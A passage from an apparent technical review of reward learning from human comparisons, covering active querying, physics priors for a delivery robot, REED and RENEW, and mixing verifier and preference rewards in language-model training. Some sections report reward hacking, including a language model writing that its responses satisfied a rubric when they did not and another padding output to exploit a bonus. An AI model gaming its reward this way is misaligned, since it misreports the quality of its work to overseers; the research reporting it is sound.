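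Most theoretical guarantees for choosing which pairs to label cover only the worst case, so they don't show how many labels this will save on a given problem. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) claims the first guarantee in which the number of labels depends on how hard the problem is.

### Asking about what the teaching missed

Expected information gain is calculated from the robot's current belief, so it can be misleading when that belief is wrong. If the delivery robot is 99% sure that the person doesn't mind a close pass, the expected information from asking drops from 0.47 bits to 0.03. The robot will then probably ask about something else, even if the person does mind.

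Demonstrations can create this kind of false confidence. Somebody teaching a robot arm to carry coffee might steer carefully around a laptop but forget to keep the mug away from themselves, and the robot may conclude that distance from people doesn't matter. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, build on earlier work that detects which features of a task the demonstrations taught poorly. They treat three kinds of feature differently:

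- If the person taught a feature well, the robot keeps what it learned.
- If the person taught it poorly, the robot discards what it learned and treats every importance as equally plausible.
- If a language model judges the feature irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, the robot assumes its importance is close to zero.

The robot then chooses questions by information gain as usual. It is now most uncertain about the poorly taught features, so it tends to ask about those. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

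In simulations of an arm carrying a utensil or a coffee cup, each starting from ten demonstrations, this informed prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% on average after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The score was the true reward of the 20 trajectories ranked highest by the learned reward in a fixed collection, so the tests didn't involve training an agent. When the method wrongly classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded good information and the robot started at a disadvantage.

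Telling people what to focus on had mixed effects in simulation. When one feature was poorly taught, results improved for the first few questions and then declined. The simulated person considered only that feature, so the answers didn't show how to weigh it against the others. Asking people only about manners has the same drawback.

Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. The informed prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. Explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced the participants' workload. But participants didn't significantly prefer having them, and some disliked focusing on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

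The study gave the method two advantages it wouldn't have in ordinary use. The researchers supplied the correct division of features, so the robot didn't have to detect it. They also told participants the goals and showed them three good trajectories, so the study tested how well people could communicate a given reward, not one of their own. The method also assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

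### Labels that nobody gave

An agent produces far more clips than people can judge. *SURF* (2022) describes a way to use the unjudged ones. The reward model predicts which clip people would prefer in each unlabelled pair, and the program treats the model's confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were human answers. It leaves out low-confidence predictions because they are often wrong.

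Pseudo-labels need no extra human time, but they add no new information about what people want. They can help only by extending existing answers to similar clips, which assumes that the model is usually right when it is confident. Suppose the delivery robot's reward model has learned from early answers that quicker is better, and nobody has yet judged a close pass. The model may confidently label close passes as better than detours, and training on those labels would reinforce the mistake.

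*SURF* also makes extra training examples by cropping the clips that people compared and keeping their answers. This assumes that people would have judged the shorter clips the same way. If somebody rejected a ten-move clip because the robot brushed past them on the ninth move, cropping the last two moves would leave eight harmless moves still labelled as rejected, and the model would learn to penalise them.

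### Scores and other kinds of answer

People can also give more informative answers. They can add reasons, like the tags in the off-road tests. They can also score each episode when it ends, on a scale with K levels, as Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*. Each score carries up to log₂ K bits, or 2 bits for four levels and 2.58 for six. It can depend on the whole history of the episode, such as whether the agent collected every coin before reaching the exit.

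In their model, the chance of each score depends on features φ of the whole episode:

P(score = i) ∝ exp(wᵢ · φ)

The program estimates a set of weights wᵢ for each level. It then picks the policy with the highest expected score plus a margin for uncertainty, which keeps the agent exploring. Elahi and colleagues assume that the designers know the features and how every action changes the state. They prove that the total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, as in Pacchiano and colleagues' bound for comparisons. The theoretical margin contains very large constants, so Elahi and colleagues used a simpler one in their experiments.

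In those experiments, an agent on a grid of 64 squares had to collect three coins, avoid a danger square and reach a goal. It learned to do this from simulated scores over 6,000 episodes, and learned more slowly when some scores were random. Elahi and colleagues didn't test comparisons on this task, so the results don't show whether using scores instead of comparisons saves any effort.

A more informative answer can lose its advantage if the person has to watch the agent for longer before giving it. A 3-second comparison with a 10% error rate gives 0.53 bits, or about 10.6 bits a minute. If the person has to watch a 15-second episode before giving one of six scores, even perfect scoring gives at most 10.3 bits a minute, and real scores would give less.

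Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of simulated feedback on ten walking, driving and robot-arm tasks:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections, which show a better version of a clip
- descriptions, which give a value to a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such groups

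The two kinds of feedback about groups generally worked best, and other kinds matched or beat ordinary comparisons on many tasks. Ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than descriptions when the team added errors. Averaging the reward models from all six kinds matched the best single kind on one running task, but on a two-legged walking task it did no better than the average of the six used separately.

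These results come from 10,000 answers of each kind, but Metz and colleagues didn't measure how much effort each kind would take people. Their demonstrations and corrections came from agents already trained on the true reward. A person giving these would have to guide the robot through each movement, and might not be able to perform the task well. Descriptions are difficult for a different reason, because people need to see a group of similar situations in a form they can judge.

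Merker and colleagues found some evidence that answering comparisons is less physically demanding than correcting a robot arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, twelve people who answered comparisons rated the physical demand at 3.8, while twelve others who moved the arm to correct it rated it at 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for hand corrections, but with such small groups that difference could easily be due to chance.

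## Building in known physics or learning it from people

A reward model learns some things from human answers that have little to do with what people want, such as how far a robot travels while braking or whether it can pass through a wall. These are facts of domain physics, the known laws and properties of the agent's world. Designers can write them down, the agent can learn them from its own movements, or people can teach them by judging clips. Depending on the method, this takes anywhere from no human time to hundreds of hours.

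### Where physics can enter

*A Survey on Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of building physical knowledge into an agent's training. The first four cases in the table come from the survey. The last is REED, a method for learning from comparisons.

| Where physics enters | Case |
|---|---|
| Reward terms | A two-legged robot earns reward when the forces and speeds it produces fit the current phase of its stride |
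| Constraints | A filter changes any command to a power grid that could lead to an unsafe state |
| Input features | A car's cruise control receives a "jam-avoiding distance", calculated from limits on speed, acceleration and spacing |
| Simulator or dynamics model | A neural network learns a system's Lagrangian, a formula built from its energies, and predicts its motion from that |
| The reward model's internal representation | A reward model also learns to predict the next state |

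In the cruise-control case, the extra input reduced collisions and made the spacing between cars more even. The agent could in principle have learned to calculate the distance, but the designers already knew how.

The walking reward is a constant plus a sum of terms, each of the form

coefficient × phase indicator × physical measurement.

A clock runs from 0 to 1 over each stride, and an indicator switches each reward term on for its part of the stride. For example, a designer could penalise force on a foot when it should be in the air, and the foot's speed when it should be on the ground. Changing the timing produces a different gait.

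The filter on the power grid uses a barrier function, B, which gives every state a number. B is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in the states where the system starts. Whenever B reaches zero, the filter must choose an action that makes B fall, so the system never enters an unsafe state. Here a neural network learns B from examples, so the protection depends on how accurately the network learns it.

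*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a reward that replaces labels. Training a program to reconstruct the paths of particles through a detector normally requires labels that record which particle caused each signal. The physics reward instead scores a path by how probable its deflections are under the law for scattering between charged particles. The survey argues that physics defines what counts as a valid solution in many such problems, and that building it in is the only way to guarantee that a learned policy respects it. But a reward term alone can't guarantee this, because the agent may break a physical law if it gets enough reward from other terms.

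With neural networks, too, designers can either discourage violations of physical laws or rule them out. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) divides methods into those that put physics in the inputs and data, in the network's architecture, or in its training loss. A loss can penalise predictions that break conservation of momentum, but the trained network may still make some. Banerjee and colleagues give Hamiltonian neural networks as an example of an architecture that respects conservation laws exactly.

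### Stopping distance and comfortable distance

Suppose the delivery robot is travelling at speed v towards a person. Friction can slow it by at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between its wheels and the floor and g is 9.81 m/s². It therefore needs a stopping distance of at least

v² / (2μg).

At 2 metres per second, the stopping distance is 0.41 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and 1.02 metres with a coefficient of 0.2. The formula requires no human answers and covers speeds the robot has never tried. The distance doesn't depend on the robot's weight, so a heavier parcel doesn't change it as long as the friction stays the same.

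The formula fails if the designers misjudge the friction. If they assume a coefficient of 0.5 and the true value is 0.2, a robot that begins braking 0.41 metres from a person will hit them at 1.55 metres per second, more than three quarters of its original speed. The formula also leaves out the robot's reaction time. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds 0.4 metres, which nearly doubles the stopping distance when the coefficient is 0.5.

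Designers can correct both errors without human feedback. They can time the robot's response and calculate the friction from one test stop in an empty corridor. If the robot is moving at speed v when its brakes engage and stops after d metres, the coefficient of friction is μ = v²/(2gd), where g is gravitational acceleration.

A barrier function B for the corridor could be the stopping distance minus the distance to the person. When B reaches zero, the robot has just enough room to stop. Braking as hard as friction allows then keeps B at zero, and the robot comes to rest touching the person. To make B fall, as the filter requires, the designers have to assume less friction than the floor provides.

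Human comparisons would be a poor substitute for this calculation. A clip doesn't show how slippery the floor is, and answers about a dry floor, however many, wouldn't give the stopping distance on a wet one.

The person may still want the robot to stay further away than 0.41 metres, even if it could certainly stop in time. The designers can't calculate this extra distance from the laws of mechanics. They have to ask people what distance they prefer, and the answer may depend on the person, which way they are facing, and how the robot looks.

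Separating the two distances can save many questions. Suppose the extra distance is between 0 and 2 metres, in steps of 10 centimetres, and is the same at every speed and on every floor. Five perfect answers could then identify the right one of the 21 possible values. If people instead had to teach the robot its whole distance separately for each combination of ten speeds and four floors, they would need to give at least 176 perfect answers to find all 40 values. A neural network might need fewer because it would share some of what it learned between speeds, but it would still be learning a formula that engineers already have.

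The designers can then enforce the stopping distance as a limit on the robot's actions and put the extra distance people want for comfort in the human term. The robot may give up some of that extra distance to deliver faster, but it must still leave enough room to stop.

### A reward model that predicts what happens next

An ordinary reward model scores a step from the state and the action alone, and its training includes no information about where the action leads. When the boxes are gone, the delivery robot can reach the square beside the person by moving forward in the middle lane or left from the right-hand lane. Both moves have the same result, but the reward model may need separate answers from people to learn that they dislike each one.

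Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that people judge outcomes more than individual actions. Their method, REED, gives the reward model some knowledge of outcomes in three steps:

1. Neural networks turn the state and the action into lists of numbers, and then combine these into a single list, or code, for the pair.
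2. A simple layer uses that code to predict the code of the next state, and training improves the prediction.
3. Another simple layer turns the same code into a reward, and training fits it to people's comparisons in the usual way.

Predicting the next state requires no human answers, so the networks can learn from every move the agent has made. In a walking test of 500,000 steps, 50 comparisons between pairs of 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 steps, or 1%. The program retrains the networks on this prediction task before each batch of questions. In the corridor, the two moves that end beside the person would tend to get similar codes, so a penalty learned for one would carry over to the other.

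The agent learns how its world behaves by moving around in it, and people only have to say which outcomes they prefer, so the designers don't need to supply any physics for this.

REED has two versions, which measure the prediction error differently. The distillation version trains the predicted code to point in the same direction as the real one. The contrastive version trains the model to pick out the real next state from a batch of candidates.

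*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to camera images and compared REED with more methods. Both papers used scripted teachers throughout. The table shows results with a teacher that makes no mistakes. Each score is the agent's performance divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training and ten runs. REED needs separate networks for the state and the action, so the 2024 paper also tested PEBBLE with those networks but without the prediction task.

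| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with REED's networks | Contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 0.21 | – | 0.62 |
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 0.38 | – | 0.83 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah running | 50 | 0.35 | – | 0.70 |
| Cheetah running | 500 | 0.86 | – | 0.94 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
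| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

The gains on the walking and running tasks are large, especially with 50 answers. On four-legged walking with 500 answers, the agent did better than one trained on the true reward.

The 2024 paper claims that REED with 50 answers performs as well as earlier methods with 500 on all three of these tasks, but its figures only partly support this. On the four-legged robot, REED scored 0.83 with 50 answers and PEBBLE scored 0.56 with 500, but two other rival methods, RUNE and MRN, reached 1.10 with 500. On the other two tasks, REED with 50 answers did about as well as PEBBLE with 200 to 300, so it needed between a quarter and a sixth as many answers, rather than a tenth. With camera images, REED beat PEBBLE on all three tasks with a tenth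 as many answers, but both scored close to zero on the running task.

The 2024 paper's main results probably swap two scores for four-legged walking with 50 answers. They list 0.31 for contrastive REED and 0.83 for the rival method MRN, but the 2022 paper and the 2024 paper's own appendix both list 0.83 for REED. If the scores were swapped, the published averages of 0.64 for REED and 0.57 for MRN should be about 0.69 and 0.52.

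The robot-arm results are weaker evidence that teaching a reward model about dynamics helps. In three of the four arm rows, PEBBLE with REED's networks but no prediction task did better than REED. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that REED's networks make no meaningful difference, which fits the walking results but not the arm results. Most of REED's gain on the arm tasks may therefore come from using networks that process the state and action separately.

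The arm tasks also caused the distillation version to collapse. Successive states in these tasks are almost identical, and the network learned to predict the next code perfectly by giving every state the same one, which left no information for a reward to use. The contrastive version avoids this because it has to pick out the real next state from a set of candidates, and it can't do that if they all have the same code.

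Metcalf and colleagues tested whether any extra training task would have helped as much by having the reward model match camera images with slightly altered copies. With 50 answers on two-legged walking, this left PEBBLE's score at 0.06, while the two versions of REED reached 0.18 and 0.28. The four-legged robot also did better with REED on average. But on the running task, image matching equalled or beat both versions of REED when the teacher gave 250 answers.

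On four-legged walking with 500 answers, making 10% of them wrong cut contrastive REED's score from 1.10 to 0.64 and PEBBLE's from 0.56 to 0.48. REED still scored higher, but its lead shrank here, even though Metcalf and colleagues report that its benefits are especially pronounced when some answers are wrong.

### When the agent practises in a learned model

A dynamics model goes further than REED's internal code by predicting the next state itself, so an agent can practise inside the model and people can judge clips it generates. The delivery robot could then try out different ways of passing people without anyone having to stand in a corridor.

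*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a 2025 method of this kind called Sim-OPRL. It learns a dynamics model from a fixed record of past behaviour, uses that model to generate clips, and collects comparisons between them. It then uses the comparisons to train a reward model, leaving the dynamics model unchanged.

An agent trained in an imperfect model will learn to exploit the model's errors, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues call model exploitation. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through a wall, the agent will plan to take that shortcut. They also mention a more serious consequence of wrong dynamics, in which a robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on, dragging the person.

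The usual defence is to train several models and either penalise the agent for going where the models' predictions disagree or stop a simulated run when it gets there. This protects the agent from many errors, but it also keeps the agent away from places that are missing from the recorded data, even though they may be good.

### Asking people which clip is realistic

RENEW uses human comparisons to repair the dynamics model. The judge sees two imagined clips and says which is more physically plausible. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a different quantity in place of the reward:

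P(A judged more realistic than B) = σ(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))

Here ℓ is the log-probability the dynamics model assigns to a clip, summed over its steps. Suppose the robot drives at a wall, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing through and 0.3 to stopping. For single-step clips, the formula reduces to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), so the model predicts that people will find passing through more realistic 67% of the time. When people choose the clip in which the robot stops, training raises the probability of stopping relative to passing through.

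People have to be asked which clip is more realistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of two clips from a maze with the same start and goal. In one, the agent takes seven steps around a wall. In the other, it passes through the wall and arrives in three. Someone asked in which clip the agent does the task better may reasonably choose the faster one. Training the dynamics model on that answer would make passing through walls seem more likely. The same person, asked which clip could really happen, would choose the longer route.

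This also matters when the answers train a reward model, as in Sim-OPRL. A preference for the three-step clip would reinforce a plan that fails when a real robot reaches a wall. Clips of real behaviour don't have this problem because they can't show anything impossible.

People are good at spotting gross physical errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that even infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing, but the researchers don't expect people to be able to judge subtler laws, such as those of fluids. In the corridor, most people would notice a robot passing through a wall, but few could tell whether the robot should have stopped in 0.41 or 0.6 metres. Judgements of realism are therefore unlikely to correct a wrong friction coefficient.

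Learning dynamics from comparisons alone takes a very large number of them. In tests on small puzzles and mazes, a model trained this way needed about a million comparisons to match or beat one trained on 1,000 recorded moves. At 3 seconds each, a million comparisons would take a person 833 hours, while a robot that makes ten decisions a second could record 1,000 moves in under two minutes. If a robot can safely record its own movements, there is little reason to learn its dynamics from human comparisons.

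Repairing an existing model is more practical. RENEW trains three networks and generates most of its clips from starting points where the networks' predictions disagree. In tests on mazes of four sizes, the initial models predicted 84% to 88% of moves correctly. After 1,600 comparisons, RENEW raised this to 94% to 97%, while choosing the starting points at random gave 90% to 93%. The program picked the most plausible of four imagined moves, and each pick counted as three comparisons, so a human judge would need to make only about 530 picks.

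Focusing comparisons on places where the model is uncertain can also stop it from forgetting what it had already learned correctly. In *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 comparisons with random starting points made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. But on two small tasks with continuous movement, random starting points gave the better model when the program compared two candidates at a time. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random choice already covered these small tasks well, and that disagreement between networks is a less reliable sign of error when movement is continuous.

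All the answers came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so RENEW still needs a test with people. The experiments also measured how well the models predicted moves, but not whether agents trained inside the repaired models stopped exploiting them, which they may not do if even one hole in a wall remains.

### Reward code from a language model

Language models offer a third source of physical knowledge, because their training text contains a great deal of mechanics. The designers describe the robot and its task, and the model writes a reward function as code. For the corridor, it might write a penalty that applies whenever the distance to the person is less than

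v² / (2 × 0.5 × 9.81) + 0.5.

This takes no human comparisons and hardly any of the designers' time. But of the three constants in the formula, only 9.81 is a fact of physics. The 0.5 in the first term is a guess about the floor, and the 0.5 at the end is a guess about how much extra room people want. All three look equally authoritative in code, so a designer who checks only that the program runs could end up with a comfort distance that nobody chose.

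Some systems test the reward functions they write. Eureka (2023), for example, has a language model write several, trains an agent on each in a simulator, and returns the results to the model so it can write better ones. This loop needs a measure of success to choose between versions. Speed and distance travelled are easy to measure, but measuring comfort still requires asking people.

Language models can also write rewards that represent the physics poorly. Agents learned walking tasks more slowly with GPT-5's rewards, and Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that language models represent the dynamics of locomotion poorly. Walking depends on how posture, speed and contact with the ground combine, whereas moving an arm to a button depends mostly on distance.

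### Comparing encoding with learning

The table compares a physical formula, such as the one for stopping distance, with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

| | Writing the physics down | Learning from people |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | None | From about 50 to tens of thousands per behaviour in simulated tests |
| Typical error | The same mistake everywhere the formula applies | Unpredictable mistakes, especially in situations nobody has judged |
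| New robot or building | Measure the constants again | Possibly collect new answers |
| Inspection | Read the formula and check its constants | Watch the agent in many situations |
| Expert time | An engineer has to know the right formula and implement it | Little for each answer, since judges need no engineering knowledge |

The case for building in a physical law is strongest when the law is well known and mistakes are dangerous. To teach a robot to avoid collisions by comparing clips, people need some clips that show collisions or near-collisions. A built-in stopping distance works from the first delivery, and the robot can obey it in situations that no clip shows. If the robot stops too late, an engineer can check the friction, speed and reaction time one by one, but there is no equivalent check for a neural reward model.

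A correct formula can still leave out what matters. For example, a robot can follow the physics of braking perfectly and still always stop one centimetre from people. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) lists some common problems with hand-written rewards: agents exploit loopholes, formulas with many factors become hard to interpret, and it is difficult to judge objectively whether a reward is any good. Accurate physics solves none of these problems. The best reason to pay for human feedback is that people who watch the robot can object to something the designers never thought of, such as a sudden swerve that is safe but alarming.

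The two approaches also differ in how well they carry over to a new place. The stopping formula still works in another building once somebody has measured the floor's friction. A preference for 80 centimetres of extra room may not carry over, because people in a hospital could want more than people in a warehouse. People might also want a different distance from a much larger robot, even in the same building.

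The REED experiments offer only limited evidence on transfer. Metcalf and colleagues froze a learned reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. On four-legged walking, when the teacher had given at least 200 answers, the new agent matched or outperformed the one that had learned alongside the reward. On two-legged walking, it usually did slightly worse. But the new agent had the same body and environment as the old one. A robot with different joints has different states and actions, so it would need new networks.

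None of these experiments compares the two approaches directly. Metcalf and colleagues compared REED with other ways of learning from comparisons, but didn't give any rival reward model the relevant physics as a formula. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that recorded movement worked much better than human-style judgements for learning dynamics from scratch, but they didn't include a hand-written simulator. Cao and colleagues found that a hand-written prior helped, but they didn't count the hours it took to write.

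A fair test would count the engineers' hours as well as the judges'. Three teams could work for the same length of time, one writing down the physics, one collecting human comparisons, and one splitting its time between the two. The researchers could then move all three robots to a wetter floor and ask the people there how they liked the way each robot passed them.

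## Task rewards and preference rewards in language models

Developers train language models on a similar combination of rewards. The task reward comes from a program that checks the response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or by running tests on code. The preference reward comes from a reward model trained on human comparisons of responses. Developers usually add a third term, which penalises the model for diverging from an earlier version of itself.

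Here the language model is the policy. An episode starts with a prompt, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the episode ends when the response is complete. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, define the verifiable reward r_ver(x, y) as 1 if the final answer in response y matches the reference answer for prompt x, and 0 otherwise. With both rewards and the penalty, training maximises

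average of [r_ver(x, y) + λ · r_human(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over the prompts and the model's own responses. Without the task reward, a fluent wrong answer could outscore a correct one. Without the human term, a correct answer buried in unreadable text would score as well as a clear one. The KL term keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable.

The offset problem from the corridor example mostly disappears because the reward model scores each response only once, at the end, however long it is, but the scale of the human term still matters.

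### The penalty for drifting

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model π has moved from the reference model π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where the sum covers all possible responses. Suppose the reference model chooses equally often between two responses. If training shifts this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. If the trained model always gives a response that the reference model gave once in a thousand times, the divergence is 6.9.

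The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's total reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model produces a particular nonsense response once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above everything else. With β at 1, the nonsense is still rare, at about 148 in a million. With β at 0.5, it makes up about 2% of responses, and with β at 0.1, the model produces almost nothing else. Developers therefore have to match β to the size of the rewards and to how large the reward model's errors might be.

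### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards computed by rules alone. One rule checked the answer and another checked the format, with equal weight. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing.

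For R1 itself, the team used four stages:

1. They fine-tuned a base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. They ran reinforcement learning with the rules and a reward for keeping to one language.
3. They fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, of which roughly a quarter had nothing to do with reasoning.
4. They ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, and used preference rewards only in the last 400.

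Guo and colleagues write the reward in the fourth stage as a sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

In practice, the type of prompt determines which of the first two applies. Rules score responses to mathematics, coding and logic prompts, and a reward model scores responses to general ones. The formula has no λ, so the balance depends largely on how many prompts of each type the team includes.

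The learning algorithm, GRPO, also makes λ less important. It samples 16 responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by ten therefore doesn't change the normalized rewards, and a reward model with large scores can't outweigh the rule-based rewards on other prompts.

The language reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the target language. The team adds it on every prompt, so it is closer to the human term in the robot's weighted sum, except that the designers wrote it by hand. It works much like a tie-breaker. Suppose four responses are all correct, and two score 1.0 for language and two score 0.9. After normalisation, the first two get +1 and the others −1, the same gap as if two answers were right and two wrong. If only the two that score 0.9 for language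 are correct, they get +1 instead. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

Most of the preference data came from a language model instead of people. According to the longer version of the work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of responses four times, with the order randomised. They kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and matched the lengths of winning and losing responses across the dataset so that the reward model wouldn't favour long ones. They trained a second reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

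The team limited preference rewards to 400 steps because they found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. They show a training run in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. This is a good reason to stop early, though it doesn't show that 400 is the right number.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before the fourth stage | Final R1 |
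|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare responses to open-ended requests. The large gains on them can't all be credited to the preference reward, because the fourth stage also included 1,300 steps without it. DeepSeek-V3 also judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the reward model learned from judgements much like the benchmark's. Votes by people are better evidence, and R1 shared first place on the public voting site Chatbot Arena a week after its release, in a ranking that adjusts for response style.

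R1's KL penalty was weak, with β at 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but set no fixed limit on it over a long run. PPO, the usual alternative to GRPO, applies the penalty to every token. The R1 team warns that this may discourage long responses, much as a penalty on each move discourages detours in the corridor.

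### Mixing the rewards or taking turns

Yin and colleagues tested several ways of combining the two kinds of reward on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Each training run used 5,000 prompts and PPO without a KL penalty. In the mixed run, half the prompts were mathematics problems scored by a verifier and half were chat prompts scored by a reward model. They divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale, which amounts to setting λ to 0.05.

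| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat with reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half and half, one reward for each | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half and half, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Verifier first, then reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
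| Reward model first, then verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Training on chat prompts with the reward model improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training with the verifier, even though the reward model had no reference answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model's score may already reflect correctness. If so, adding it to a verifier's score on the same prompt would count correctness twice.

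In the half-and-half runs, using the verifier for mathematics raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points, or 12 problems out of 500, and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.5 points. Running the verifier first gave the best mathematics scores, but the two-stage runs had twice as much training as the others. The team tried dividing only by 20, so the results don't show how sensitive the mixture is to λ.

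### Paying for manners only when the answer is right

Developers can also multiply the two rewards together, so that a response earns points for good behaviour only to the extent that it is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) multiplies the behaviour rewards by f · σ(f), where f is a correctness score. The multiplier is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when f is 0.5 and 0.73 when f is 1. But if the model almost never answers correctly, the multiplier removes nearly all the behaviour reward, and learning may never start.

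The ablations in *What Broke & Why* are unfinished: one ran out of memory, one was on hold and another hadn't begun. *VeriGate* (2026) offers a more direct test. It compares a verifier-based gate with adding the verifier's result to every step's reward at fixed weights from 0 to 1, and finds that the gate works better. However, the other reward in that test scored reasoning steps, not human preferences.

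Giving a bonus only to responses that pass a verifier doesn't stop the model from exploiting the bonus in the responses that pass. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a bonus of this kind for text to which the reference model assigns high probability. The bonus was meant to preserve response quality, which the verifier doesn't measure, but the model learned to write long, repetitive text. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

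This bonus resembles one half of the KL penalty. The penalty can be rewritten as

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average log π_ref(y|x) + entropy of π

where entropy measures how varied the model's responses are. The bonus rewarded likely text without the entropy term, so the model had no incentive to keep its responses varied.

Other developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. A language model judges each criterion, and the program combines the results into one reward (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). This extends scoring to tasks without a single right answer, but makes training depend heavily on the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides criteria into those that require the judge to extract a specific value and fuzzy ones for which it only awards credit. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly wrote that its responses satisfied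 the rubric, even when they lacked the required explanation, and the judge could still give them high scores.

### When the score rises and quality falls

As training continues, a model's score from a learned reward model can keep rising while the real quality of its responses levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. A response's score is partly its true quality and partly the reward model's error, so choosing high-scoring responses also favors those the reward model overrates. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, half of a chosen response's lead over the average is error. Quality would then improve more slowly, but it wouldn't fall. It falls when the highest scores come mostly from errors, as with the one-in-a-million nonsense.

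Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its judgements. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger proxies and more data reduced overoptimisation in this setup.

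Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty raised the proxy's score at a given divergence but brought no measurable gain in the gold reward. In their experiments, the penalty therefore offered little benefit over stopping training earlier. R1's 400-step limit is a cruder form of early stopping.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a model can safely move from its reference for a given number of comparisons. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

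√min(log M, K)

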